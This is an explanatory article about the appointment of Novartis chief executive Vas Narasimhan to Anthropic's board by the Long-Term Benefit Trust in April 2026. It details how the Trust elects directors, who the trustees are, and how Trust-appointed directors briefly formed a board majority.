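# Vas Narasimhan's appointment to Anthropic's board by the Long-Term Benefit Trust

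## What happened in April 2026?

On Tuesday 14 April 2026, Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops the Claude AI models, announced Vas Narasimhan as a new member of its board of directors. Narasimhan is a physician and the chief executive of the Swiss drug company Novartis. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust), not Anthropic's managers or investors, chose him. The Trust is an outside body whose main power is to elect some of Anthropic's directors. Its members, the trustees, hold no stock in the company.

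With Narasimhan's appointment, Anthropic's board gained its first executive from the pharmaceutical industry, and directors chosen by the Trust became a majority. To understand why that majority matters, a reader needs to know what directors do and who can ordinarily remove them.

### Boards, stockholders and public benefit corporations

Anthropic is a Delaware corporation, so its board of directors, rather than its stockholders, manages its business or directs the people who do. Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors* sets this rule and allows exceptions in the certificate of incorporation, the founding document that a company files with the state. Anthropic has used its certificate to change who elects the board.

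Most directors do not work at the company day to day. The board influences the company most by selecting and overseeing the chief executive, whose team hires and manages everyone else. The board also has the general power to make business decisions, though some major transactions also need the stockholders' consent, as the state explains in Delaware Corporate Law's *The Delaware Way*. All directors, whoever elected them, owe the corporation and its stockholders a duty of care (roughly, to inform themselves properly before they decide) and a duty of loyalty (to put the company's interests before their own).

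Stockholders control a company indirectly, through their power to elect directors, remove them, and sue them for breach of duty. If each share carries one vote, an investor with more than half of the shares can usually choose the whole board and, through it, the chief executive. A company can change this by issuing several classes of stock with different voting rights. Many companies also pay their directors partly in stock, so the directors gain when the other stockholders gain. Anthropic argued in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the 2023 post that introduced the Trust, that all of these mechanisms push directors towards the stockholders' financial returns. Customers, suppliers and employees can at least bargain with a company over prices and terms, but members of the general public usually have no contract with it and no vote, even though its actions may harm them.

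A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a specific public purpose written into its certificate of incorporation. Anthropic set out these obligations at the front of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October 2026 before selling shares to the public. The filing gives Anthropic's purpose as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of ...".

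Suppose Anthropic's board had to decide whether to release a profitable model that carried some risk to the public. Directors of a public benefit corporation can cite that risk as a reason to hold the model back, because the law tells them to consider it. But the law does not specify how much weight each interest gets, and it gives the people at risk no way to punish a board that gives their interests little weight. Stockholders who dislike the delay can still vote for different directors. Anthropic pointed out this limit of its own legal form in 2023, saying that public benefit status permits directors to consider the public but does not make them answerable to it.

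Anthropic created the Trust to try to fill that gap by changing who elects its directors. The Trust holds Class T stock, a special class of shares that carries no claim on the company's profits but lets the trustees elect and remove a set number of directors. Other stockholders elect the rest.

### The announcement and the reasons in it

Anthropic began its announcement by saying that the Trust had appointed Narasimhan. It then described him as a physician-scientist who shares the company's conviction that healthcare and the life sciences are among the fields where AI could do most to improve human life. Three people gave different reasons for the choice.

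Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a co-founder, pointed to Narasimhan's experience with regulation. He has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines in one of the world's most heavily regulated industries. Amodei compared this to Anthropic's daily problem of getting powerful technology to people "safely and at scale". A drug company has to prove that a product is safe before selling it, and then supply it to very large numbers of people.

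Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs the Trust, said its role is to appoint directors who will make sure that Anthropic responsibly balances its commitment to stockholders against its public benefit mission as it grows. In Shah's account, Narasimhan qualified through a career spent "stewarding breakthrough science responsibly". Of the three statements, only Shah's came from the body that made the appointment. He did not say how the trustees had searched, whom else they had considered, or what they expected Narasimhan to do if the two commitments conflicted.

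Narasimhan gave AI's usefulness in medicine as his own reason for joining, saying it was already speeding up work on the biology of disease and drug design. He credited Anthropic with setting the standard for developing AI to benefit humanity. In a separate LinkedIn post he was slightly more guarded, writing that "speed alone isn't the goal" and that how people build, govern and apply these tools matters just as much.

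Anthropic wrote that with this appointment, directors appointed by the Trust "now make up a majority of the Board". It reported this in a single sentence in the middle of the text, after a short description of the company's legal form, and none of the three mentioned it.

### The board after the appointment

Narasimhan joined six other directors. Chief executive Dario Amodei and Daniela Amodei are co-founders of Anthropic. Yasmin Razavi held the seat that belongs to holders of preferred stock, which private companies typically sell to investors. Jay Kreps was chief executive of the software company Confluent, and Reed Hastings was chairman of Netflix. Chris Liddell had joined in February. He is a former chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors and was an official in the first Trump administration, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Names Former Microsoft, GM Executive Liddell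 to Board* (2026).

Anthropic said that directors appointed by the Trust now made up a majority of its seven-member board, which requires at least four, but it did not list them. On the day of the announcement, the trade journalist Buntz (2026) noted in *Anthropic’s oversight trust just hit majority control* that the company had attributed only three directors to the Trust: Kreps, Hastings and now Narasimhan. The claim of a majority therefore implied a fourth whom Anthropic had not identified.

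The Trust most likely chose Liddell too. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) on the discussion forum LessWrong, worked through the seats that October. Holders of common stock elect two directors, the two Amodeis, and holders of preferred stock elect one, Razavi. The remaining four seats belong to the Trust, so Liddell must hold one of them, although Anthropic's announcement of his appointment did not mention the Trust. If this is right, the Trust had chosen three of the six sitting directors before Narasimhan arrived, and his appointment gave its choices a majority.

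Anthropic said in 2023 that the Trust would elect a majority of the board within four years. Narasimhan's appointment in April 2026 carried out that plan by bringing the number of directors elected by the Trust to four.

### A director, not a trustee

The Long-Term Benefit Trust appointed Narasimhan to Anthropic's board, though people often mistakenly say he joined the Trust itself. His official Novartis biography, *Vasant Narasimhan*, lists him as a board member of Anthropic from 2026.

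Appointments to the board and to the Trust are easy to confuse because Anthropic announced both in 2026, in much the same form. In January, Anthropic (2026) announced that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the Supreme Court of California, had become a trustee. In July, Anthropic (2026) announced that Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, had also become one. When Narasimhan joined the board in April, there were three trustees, by Buntz's count: Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity; Richard Fontaine of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington; and Cuéllar.

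Trustees and directors have different powers. Trustees vote on who holds the Trust's seats on the board, and they elect new trustees. They do not sit on the board, so Bernanke has no vote when the directors choose a chief executive or settle a question about the business. Narasimhan votes on those decisions as one of seven directors. He has no vote on who becomes a trustee, and the trustees can remove him from the board.

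The trustees who chose Narasimhan hold no equity in Anthropic, under a rule meant to keep the share price from influencing their judgment. News reports often mention this alongside his name, but it describes the trustees. Anthropic did not say in April whether he would own stock, though directors of American companies commonly do.

### How the press reported it

The news agency Reuters led with Narasimhan's background in the drug industry. *Anthropic adds Novartis CEO Vas Narasimhan to its board* (Das, 2026) was one sentence long in its first version and presented him as the first pharmaceutical executive on the board. A longer version by Das mentioned the Trust in the fourth paragraph, as the independent body that appointed him, and then noted reports that Anthropic might go public that year. Neither version mentioned that directors appointed by the Trust had become a majority of the board.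 Since other outlets reprint Reuters stories, many readers will have read the news in this form.

The biotechnology press made the same choice, for readers with an obvious interest in it. In Fierce Biotech's *Novartis CEO Vas Narasimhan joins Anthropic’s board* the subject was the growing bond between drug companies and Silicon Valley, and the Trust did not come up at all. BioSpace's *Novartis CEO joins Anthropic board, embedding AI in the heart of biopharma* credited the Trust with selecting Narasimhan but left out the majority. BioCentury's *Novartis’ Narasimhan joins Anthropic board* (2026), a notice in a roundup of management changes, likewise opened with healthcare. (It bears the date 15 April because BioCentury stamps its articles in universal time; in San Francisco it was still the evening of the 14th.)

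This emphasis reflected Anthropic's expansion into life sciences and healthcare. Anthropic had released a version of Claude for the life sciences in October 2025 and one for healthcare in January 2026. Sanofi, Novo Nordisk and AbbVie, all competitors of Novartis, were using its services, and earlier in April Anthropic had bought Coefficient Bio, a small New York startup, for $400 million, as BioSpace reported. Appointing a drug company's chief executive to the board looked like the next step in that expansion.

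Fierce Biotech also raised a political problem that Anthropic's announcement did not mention. Anthropic was then in a legal dispute with the Pentagon over the use of its models. It had gone to court to contest its designation as a "supply chain risk", and President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Novartis, which had recently made a drug pricing agreement with the Trump administration, declined to comment on possible repercussions and only congratulated Narasimhan.

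Two trade publications outside biotechnology did report that the appointment gave Trust-appointed directors a majority on the board. Buntz, writing for *Research & Development World*, put this shift in control in the headline and treated the drug industry angle as secondary. Two days later, *Anthropic appoints Novartis Chief Executive Officer to board* (Tarre, 2026), on the technology site IT Brief New Zealand, opened with the appointment and mentioned the majority in the third paragraph.

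Control of the board drew more attention as Anthropic prepared to go public. In October, shortly before Anthropic filed its prospectus, the Swiss business magazine Bilanz ran a Wall Street Journal article in German. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) (roughly, "Who really has a say at Anthropic before the stock market listing") opened with the Trust, which it called opaque, and the Trust's right to choose four of the seven directors.

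## What is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and how does it choose directors?

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust because it expected AI to affect many people who have no dealings with the company. Economists call a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction an "externality". Smoke drifting from a factory over its neighbours is one example. In its 2023 post about the Trust, Anthropic also cited banks, whose failure can endanger the whole financial system, and weapons manufacturers, whose products can endanger national security. It argued that AI might create externalities on an unprecedented scale, including economic disruption, threats to humanity, and enormous gains in health and safety.

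Law usually deals with some of this. A factory, for example, has to obey pollution rules whoever sits on its board. Anthropic thought AI was advancing too fast for laws and social norms to keep up, so more depended on how AI companies governed themselves. It saw a weakness in that governance, because even a public benefit corporation's directors answer only to its stockholders.

Anthropic expected this weakness to matter only in rare and extreme situations. It argued that commercial success and public benefit usually support each other, because safety research needs the most advanced models, which are expensive. But suppose a competitor is close to releasing a powerful new model, and Anthropic could release its own first by cutting short its tests for catastrophic risks. Directors who owe their seats to stockholders have a reason to hurry. Anthropic hoped that having the trustees choose directors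 would give those directors a reason to finish the tests.

That reasoning depends on who the trustees are, what they get to see and who can replace them. A trustee who owns no Anthropic stock gains nothing when the company releases a model early, but may still lack the knowledge to judge the tests or the time to follow them.

### From a committee to a trust

In 2021 Anthropic wrote an early version of the Trust, the "Long-Term Benefit Committee", into the documents for its Series A funding round. (Private companies sell stock in rounds labeled by letter.) The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023, and Anthropic used the time to redesign it. It brought in lawyers and legal scholars from Yale, Harvard and the law firm Wilson Sonsini to help with the design and to "red team" it (look for weak points).

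Three of those lawyers (Morley, Berger and Simmerman) then explained the design publicly in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), where they disclosed that they had served as Anthropic's outside counsel. They had helped draft documents that almost nobody else had seen, so their account is valuable evidence of what the terms are, but weaker evidence of how well those terms would work.

The Trust took its present form in 2023. As Anthropic closed its Series C round, it amended its certificate of incorporation to create Class T stock. This stock allowed the trustees to elect directors, whose number would rise in stages to a majority of the board. Anthropic also created a board seat for its Series C and later investors.

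Anthropic noted in its 2026 prospectus that the trustees cannot use Class T stock to vote on matters put to stockholders generally. The Trust owned 1,000 Class T shares until September 2026, when Anthropic combined them into one, according to loops. The number of shares does not affect the trustees' power, because the right to elect directors belongs to the class as a whole.

Legally, the trustees choose a director by voting the Class T stock for a candidate, who takes one of the board seats they elect.

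Outsiders know much less about what happens before the vote. Neither of the 2023 accounts explains how the trustees find or compare candidates. Morley and colleagues wrote that the trustees must consult the company on "certain key matters", but the only one they named was the appointment of new trustees. The trustees may also have had to consult Anthropic's managers before choosing Narasimhan. In early October 2026, loops inferred from references in the certificate that the Trust was party to a Voting Agreement, which was unpublished at the time. That agreement might oblige the trustees to choose directors in particular ways.

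### A trust with a purpose instead of beneficiaries

Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust as a "purpose trust", a form allowed in Delaware that has a goal instead of beneficiaries. In an ordinary trust, trustees look after property for particular people, such as a donor's grandchildren, who can sue if the trustees neglect their duties. The Trust has the same purpose as the company, and its trustees must use their powers to ensure that Anthropic responsibly balances that purpose with its other duties as a public benefit corporation.

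The Trust has five voting trustees. A Delaware trust company also serves as "Administrative Trustee", with narrow duties that keep the Trust under Delaware's law and courts.

A purpose trust has no beneficiaries to enforce it, so someone else must have that power. Morley and colleagues explained that the Trust Agreement gives it to Anthropic and to groups of stockholders who have owned a large enough share of the company for long enough. They did not give the thresholds or mention anyone who could go to court on behalf of the general public.

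Anthropic created the Trust because directors answered only to stockholders, so it is awkward that it gave the company and its long-standing stockholders the power to enforce the trustees' duties. They would have an obvious motive to sue trustees who ignored the company's finances. They would have less reason to sue trustees who were too easy on the company, although a stockholder who cared about the mission might still do so.

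### What the trustees get to see

The certificate of incorporation requires Anthropic to tell the trustees in advance about certain actions that could significantly change the company or its business. loops, who read the version in force in October 2026, gave as examples the transfer of a sufficiently capable AI model to someone else and the transfer of a majority of the company's shares.

Advance notice is weaker than a veto. Trustees who objected to a transfer would have to either persuade the directors to stop it or replace the directors they had elected. The Wall Street Journal article in Bilanz said the Trust could block important decisions, but neither Anthropic nor its lawyers described such a power in 2023. The trustees' control over the directors they elect could have much the same effect if the notice came early enough for them to act.

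A separate agreement lets the trustees request any information and resources from Anthropic that are reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose, which Morley and colleagues called a broad power. The company can refuse for certain reasons, such as to protect confidential information about customers or because a request would take clearly unreasonable effort or expense for what the Trust would gain. Applying the second exception means judging how useful the information would be to the trustees, who may not be able to argue well for its value before they have seen it. The lawyers did not say who settles such a disagreement.

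### How people become trustees

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees in 2023, after a year of searching and interviewing. Since then the trustees have elected their own successors. Morley and colleagues compared this to how a hospital's directors choose new directors.

Before the trustees appoint someone, they must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive and consider their views. The company's managers have no vote, and neither 2023 account mentions a veto. Managers do meet at least some of the candidates. In Anthropic's 2025 announcement that Richard Fontaine had joined, he said his conversations with Dario and Daniela Amodei and with the Trust's team had made clear that the company took the challenges of AI seriously.

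Trustees serve one-year terms. The lawyers presented this as a form of accountability, because the trustees regularly have to reconsider one another. A trustee who falls out with the others can also lose the seat within months. Depending on the other trustees, this could protect the Trust from a poor trustee or discourage a dissenting one.

The trustees hold no Anthropic stock, but they are paid. When Ben Bernanke joined in July 2026, Anthropic said that trustees were "compensated only for their time and service", but it gave no amount. The amount matters because trustees have to win re-election every year, and a very large fee, unlike a small one, could make them reluctant to cause trouble for fear of losing it.

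### The trustees who chose Narasimhan

Nine people had served as trustees by late October 2026.

| Trustee | Position on joining | Joined | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neil "Buddy" Shah (chair) | Chief executive, Clinton Health Access Initiative | 2023 | |
| Kanika Bahl | Chief executive, Evidence Action | 2023 | January 2026 |
| Zach Robinson | Interim chief executive, Effective Ventures US | 2023 | January 2026 |
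| Jason Matheny | Chief executive, RAND Corporation | 2023 | December 2023 |
| Paul Christiano | Founder, Alignment Research Center | 2023 | April 2024 |
| Richard Fontaine | Chief executive, Center for a New American Security | June 2025 | |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | President, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace | January 2026 | August 2026 |
| Ben Bernanke | Distinguished fellow, Brookings Institution | July 2026 | |
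| Christopher Stubbs | Professor of physics and astronomy, Harvard University | October 2026 | |

The Trust had all five of its trustees for only about three months. Matheny left in December 2023 to avoid possible conflicts of interest with policy work at RAND, a research organisation that advises governments. Christiano left in April 2024 to become head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, includes Anthropic's explanation of both departures. Anthropic said the trustees would elect replacements "in due course".

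The next new trustee, Fontaine, was appointed more than a year later, on 7 June 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. That brought the number of trustees to four. It fell back to three in January 2026, when Cuéllar joined and Bahl and Robinson finished their terms.

Anthropic's announcements support Buntz's count of three trustees in April 2026. Shah, Fontaine and Cuéllar remained after the January changes, and in July Anthropic wrote that Bernanke was joining the same three. Unless someone joined and left in between without an announcement, these three chose Narasimhan while two of the five seats were empty.

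Only three trustees made the choice that gave Trust-appointed directors their majority. If the trustees decide by simple majority, two votes were enough. Cuéllar had served for less than three months and Fontaine for about ten, so only Shah had long experience of the Trust. All three were also running other organisations at the time. Trustees with such jobs can still find time to appoint a good director, but it is harder to follow the details of a fast-moving AI company alongside another full-time post.

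The empty seats filled slowly. After Bernanke's appointment, the Chinese financial journalist 杨 reported in *前美联储主席伯南克加入Anthropic治理机构，参与监督AI风险与公共利益* (roughly, "Former Fed chair Bernanke joins Anthropic governance body, helping to oversee AI risks and the public interest") that Anthropic expected to add one more trustee. The number of trustees then dropped back to three when Cuéllar left in August.

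Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, wondered in an online comment that summer whether investors had voted to make the Trust smaller. Later reporting suggests that they had not. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Stubbs filled one of two open seats when he joined on 21 October. That left four trustees and one vacancy, so the Trust still had five seats. Shah was still chair when Anthropic filed its prospectus later that month, as Reuters journalists reported in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026).

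### How independent are the trustees?

The rule against owning stock removes the most obvious conflict of interest, since even a tiny holding could have made a trustee rich. Anthropic's valuation was $965 billion in May 2026, according to Kahn, and reports in October suggested that the stock market listing could value the company at more than $2 trillion.

Cuéllar's departure exposed a gap in this protection. In August 2026 he became Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, managing the company's relations with the US government. He reports to Daniela Amodei (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy*). In April he had been one of three trustees responsible for checking on the company's leaders, and less than four months later he was working for one of them. There is no evidence that the prospect of a job affected his choice of Narasimhan. But a trustee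 who owns no stock can still hope for a senior job at Anthropic, which could be worth a great deal.

By contrast, Matheny gave up his seat to prevent a possible conflict of interest, though it concerned his work at RAND rather than a job at Anthropic.

Stubbs had weaker ties to the company. As an AI adviser to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, he had helped its members get access to leading AI models, including Claude. His successor in that role had spent the previous year on leave working with Anthropic. When The Harvard Crimson asked Stubbs to comment on joining the Trust, he referred all questions to Anthropic (*Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down*, 2026). None of this gives him a financial interest in the company, but it is odd for a member of an independent body to refer press questions to the company that the body is meant to check.

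The trustees also advise Anthropic's board and leaders on critical decisions about AI's risks, and Bernanke was to contribute to the company's economic research as well. A trustee who works alongside the staff will probably learn more about the company than one who only reads reports, but may find it harder to vote against people who have become colleagues. Morley and colleagues acknowledged that the design aimed for both independence and "a close working relationship" with the company.

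The Next Web's *Anthropic puts the man who steered the Fed through 2008* (2026) reports a dispute over how much the Trust matters. Sceptics pointed to the rival AI company OpenAI, where a board with a public mission gave way under pressure from staff and investors. Supporters replied that trustees with no money at stake were still a meaningful check, and that Bernanke's reputation would make the Trust harder to ignore. That argument is strongest if trustees are willing to object in public, because a famous trustee who disagrees only in private puts much less pressure on the company.

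The trustees are formally fairly independent of Anthropic's managers. No term that Anthropic or its lawyers described in 2023 lets managers vote on new trustees or overrule the trustees' choice of directors. The trustees are less independent of the stockholders, because a large enough supermajority of them can change the Trust without the trustees' consent. Outsiders could do little to check the details before the listing. In October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the terms governing the Trust remained undisclosed, and loops called on Anthropic to publish both the Trust Agreement and the Voting Agreement.

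### Fewer specialists in AI safety

In 2023 Anthropic described the trustees as people with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Christiano was the clearest example of expertise in AI safety. He had founded the Alignment Research Center, which works on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. The trustees who joined after he left came from foreign policy, law, economics and physics.

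Zach Stein-Perlman, a frequent critic of the Trust's arrangements, had raised this concern on LessWrong before the later appointments. In a comment that Kingston quoted, he called it "maybe quite concerning" if the Trust's two AI safety experts had left without similar replacements while the trustees were also putting people from other fields on the board. By the summer of 2026, Kingston thought that the trustees covered some dangers of AI well, particularly its effects on foreign policy and the economy, but that they seemed to have less expertise in alignment and in the danger of people losing control of AI systems. Kingston noted, however, that Bernanke had endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book about that danger.

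Stubbs, who joined in October, did not obviously bring expertise in AI safety. He is best known for work on the accelerating expansion of the universe and belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government on defence and technology. Kahn reported that his recent writing on AI concerned how scientists can reproduce research when a model gives different answers to the same question. A week later, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the Trust still looked like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". In the prospectus he was responding to, Anthropic again listed AI safety first among the areas of expertise that trustees are meant to have.

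The contrast with 2023 is smaller than it may appear. Three of the first five trustees ran charities or similar organisations, so specialists in AI safety were never a majority. Cuéllar also had some relevant experience from helping to lead a California working group on the most advanced AI models.

Anthropic explained why the trustees come from many fields when it announced Cuéllar's appointment, saying that the Trust's membership reflected AI's implications for global health, international security and society as a whole. In the same announcement, Shah said the Trust needed leaders who understood how AI was changing the balance of power between nations. On this view, a trustee needs sound judgment about institutions more than the ability to evaluate a model.

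That is a reasonable position for choosing directors. Selecting someone to oversee a large company requires knowledge of people and organisations, which Shah, Fontaine and Cuéllar all had. The position is less convincing when directors must decide whether a model is too dangerous to release, which is the situation Anthropic used to justify the Trust. To judge whether their directors had decided well, the trustees would have to understand the evidence on the model's risks. They can ask Anthropic for information and resources, but they would then depend on the company they are checking for much of what they know.

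## How did the Trust's directors become a majority, and did they stay one?

When Anthropic created the Trust's special stock in 2023, the trustees could fill one of the board's five seats. According to Morley and colleagues, that number was due to rise to two and then to three, a majority, as time passed or Anthropic raised enough money. Anthropic promised that the Trust would elect a majority within four years in any event.

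The company went slowly partly because it regarded the Trust as an experiment and wanted time to correct mistakes in the design. It also guessed that a young company runs best when few people have a say, and that a mature one needs more checks because it affects society more.

### When the right to a majority took effect

Under Anthropic's certificate of incorporation, the trustees would gain their third seat on 24 May 2027, or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion in total, whichever came first.

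Anthropic's fundraising brought the date forward a long way. The company had raised $7 billion in a single year, mostly from Amazon and Google, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*, published in May 2024. TIME's reporter had seen a copy of the incorporation documents, and Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, said the company had already passed the funding milestones. On that timetable, the trustees could elect a second director from July 2024 and a third from November 2024. Counting back eight months from November suggests the board made its finding about the $6 billion in March.

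People who later read the certificate also concluded that the trustees gained the right to elect a majority of the board in November 2024. That was about two and a half years before the latest possible date, because large investors had put in so much money so quickly. Amazon and Google did not get a say in electing directors in return for their investments. Israel told TIME that neither company owned voting shares.

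The Trust had the right to elect three directors, but it would fill those seats in stages, according to a commenter on *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. The trustees would first elect a fifth director, since the board then had only four. Later they would replace Luke Muehlhauser, who worked at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, and Daniela Amodei. Stockholders would fill the other two seats, which Dario Amodei and Yasmin Razavi held.

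The trustees could not choose three new directors on a five-seat board without removing a founder, which made replacing Daniela Amodei awkward. Another commenter on the same post believed that her seat passed to the Trust in November 2024 and that the trustees left her in it.

### How the seats filled

The table shows the directors the trustees had chosen and the number they had the right to choose. It counts Chris Liddell as the Trust's choice, which is likely but not certain.

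| Date | Change | Sitting directors | Chosen by the Trust | Seats the Trust could fill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early May 2024 | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Razavi and Muehlhauser on the board | 4 | 0 | 1 of 5 |
| 29 May 2024 | Jay Kreps joins, Muehlhauser leaves | 4 | 1 | 1 of 5 |
| July 2024 | Trust gains a second seat | 4 | 1 | 2 of 5 |
| November 2024 | Trust gains a third seat | 4 | 1 | 3 of 5 |
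| 2025 | Reed Hastings joins | 5 | 2 | 3 of 5 |
| 13 February 2026 | Chris Liddell joins | 6 | 3 | Unclear |
| 14 April 2026 | Vas Narasimhan joins | 7 | 4 | 4 of 7 |
| 22 May 2026 | Kreps leaves | 6 | 3 | 4 of 7 |

Kreps was the first director the trustees elected. Anthropic explained the choice mostly in commercial terms, praising his experience building and scaling technology companies and his knowledge of data infrastructure, which would help the company make products for business customers. The board stayed at four because Muehlhauser stepped down at the same time to concentrate on his work at Open Philanthropy. One commenter on LessWrong wished Anthropic had replaced Muehlhauser with somebody focused on AI safety.

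The trustees were furthest from using their full power to appoint directors in the months after November 2024, when they could choose three of the five but had chosen only Kreps. They chose a second, Hastings, in 2025.

Bloomberg noted that Liddell had played a key role in taking General Motors public. That was useful experience for Anthropic, which would file draft papers for its own stock market listing four months later.

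Liddell was the sixth director, so Anthropic must have enlarged its five-seat board by February 2026. By April the board had seven seats, which loops found were divided four to three between the Trust and the other stockholders. The five-seat board had been divided three to two, so each side gained one seat.

That extra stockholder seat may have let the trustees choose a majority of the board without removing co-founder Daniela Amodei, since both she and Dario Amodei could now sit in seats elected by common stockholders.

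### Did the Trust choose Liddell?

When Anthropic announced Kreps and Hastings as directors, it credited the Trust with their appointments. When it announced Liddell in February 2026, it said only that stockholders and the Trust elect its board, without saying which of them had elected him.

The case for the Trust rests on loops's process of elimination, which depends on having matched the Amodeis to the right seats. This is a weak point because the certificate assigns seats to classes of stock, not to named people.

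Kingston at first reasoned similarly, but changed his mind after Zach Stein-Perlman suggested to him that Anthropic was counting Daniela Amodei as the Trust's fourth director, since she had held a seat the Trust controlled. On this view, stockholders elected Liddell, which would explain why Anthropic did not mention the Trust when he joined.

The dates make this less likely. If Daniela Amodei counted as a Trust director from November 2024, the Trust already had a majority in 2025, when she, Kreps and Hastings were three of the five directors. Anthropic would then have had little reason to write in April 2026, when Narasimhan joined, that directors appointed by the Trust "now" made up a majority. Counting Liddell instead of her gives two of five directors in 2025, three of six in February 2026 and four of seven in April, which fits the announcement. Calling Daniela Amodei "Trust-appointed"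 would also be odd if the trustees had merely declined to remove her.

Both readings give the same totals, but they differ on how independent the majority is. Liddell has no management job at Anthropic. A majority that depended on the company's president would be a much weaker check on its managers. Anthropic could settle the question by publishing which class of stock elected each director.

### Was the Trust slow to use its power?

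Critics began asking about delays when the Trust made its first appointment. Anthropic announced Kreps's appointment soon after *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* appeared, and one commenter suspected that the company was behind schedule and wanted to avoid bad publicity. Another thought the timing was a coincidence or the result of questions inside Anthropic. The first commenter then agreed that the appointment had probably been in the works for a while. Nobody in the exchange had evidence of when the trustees had started looking.

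The trustees could elect a majority of the board from November 2024, but directors they had chosen did not become a majority until April 2026, about 17 months later.

While the board still had five members, a critic in an online debate called it concerning that the trustees had taken so long over their appointments and had left some of their own seats empty. A defender replied that the trustees had no deadline for appointing anyone, that the critic was counting from the first day they legally could, and that it was reasonable to spend a few months finding the right person. The critic conceded the point about dates but still thought the delay was too long.

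Another participant, a former management consultant, doubted that the number of occupied seats was a good measure of a board. Trustees may keep a list of people they could appoint immediately in an emergency. Otherwise, they may prefer to wait for a better candidate, who might first need to sell shares in a competitor or complete a waiting period after a government job.

This is a fair defence of leaving a seat empty for a while. An unused right to elect directors still gives the trustees some influence, because everyone at the company knows they could use it. The defence is weaker for a long vacancy, because a director appointed in an emergency might have to judge a dangerous model within days of first seeing how the company works. Outsiders also do not know whether the trustees had any such list.

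Two other circumstances partly explain the delay. The trustees were short-handed, with only three in office between April 2024 and June 2025. And once Hastings joined, all five board seats were filled, so to add a third director of their own, the trustees would have had to remove Daniela Amodei or wait for a larger board. The complaint is therefore strongest for the period before Hastings arrived, when the trustees had the right to fill an empty seat.

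Measured against the promise of 2023, Anthropic was early. April 2026 was 13 months ahead of the certificate's final date of 24 May 2027.

### The majority lasted 38 days

Kreps announced on LinkedIn on 22 May 2026 that he had stepped down after two years. loops presumed that Kreps had a conflict of interest, but gave no details. Four days before the announcement, *Anthropic*, Palazzolo's organisation chart for the technology news site The Information, still listed him among the seven directors.

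His departure left three directors chosen by the Trust (Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan) and three elected by other stockholders (Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Razavi). Trust-appointed directors had been a majority for 38 days, counting from the announcement of Narasimhan's appointment.

Under the certificate that loops read, an even split did not create a stalemate, because the chief executive breaks ties if he is also a director and has no conflict of interest in the matter. Dario Amodei was both chief executive and a director.

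Suppose the directors vote on whether to release a model, and the three chosen by the Trust want to wait for more tests. In early May, with Kreps, they would have won by four votes to three. In June they would have tied at three each, and Dario Amodei could have broken the tie in favor of release. Without the tie-break rule, the proposal to release would ordinarily have failed, because a motion needs more votes for than against. With the rule, the Trust's directors could no longer pass or block a decision unless they persuaded at least one of the other three.

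Dario Amodei would presumably have had a conflict of interest in a vote on his own dismissal and been unable to break a tie. But a tied motion would still have failed.

These examples depend on directors voting according to who elected them, which they have no obligation to do. All directors owe the same legal duties, and most boards settle most questions without a close vote. Nobody has reported a three-to-three split on Anthropic's board.

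Still, the vacancy came at an important time. Kahn reported that Anthropic confidentially filed draft listing documents in June, and the company amended its certificate of incorporation in September. On 7 October loops wrote that the trustees had yet to replace Kreps and urged them to do so promptly. By then the seat had been empty for four and a half months, more than three times as long as the majority had lasted. The trustees did elect a new trustee, Ben Bernanke, in July.

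### Four of seven seats, three of six directors

Did the Trust lose its majority in May 2026? The answer depends on whether one counts seats or people.

After Kreps left, the Trust had chosen only three of the six sitting directors, which is not a majority. It still had the right to fill a majority of the board's authorised seats (four of seven), a count that includes vacant seats.

Anthropic used the first measure in its prospectus, telling prospective investors on 26 October 2026 that the directors elected by the Trust "together will constitute a majority of the authorized members" of its board. That is correct whether or not the fourth seat is filled. Its April announcement counted sitting directors instead, so that claim of a majority stopped being true when Kreps left.

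Only sitting directors can vote, so they determine what the board would decide now. Authorised seats show what the trustees could change by electing directors. The Trust kept its fourth seat in May 2026, and the trustees could have regained a majority by electing one person, but for months they did not.

Older descriptions of the Trust add to the confusion. In the summer of 2026, the page Anthropic referred readers to still described the Trust's majority in the future tense, which Kingston found strange. As late as 21 October, Kahn wrote that the Trust could elect a growing share of the board and "eventually a majority", almost two years after the Trust gained the right to elect one. Kingston answered "Kinda" to the question of whether the Trust elected a majority, as Anthropic had promised.

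### Who was on the board at the listing?

Anthropic (2026) announced the completion of its stock market offering on 20 November. It is unclear whether the trustees had filled the fourth seat by then. The latest firm evidence is loops's post of 7 October, which describes the seat as vacant. Two weeks later Kahn described the board as having seven members, but he did not mention a new director and may have been counting the vacant seat.

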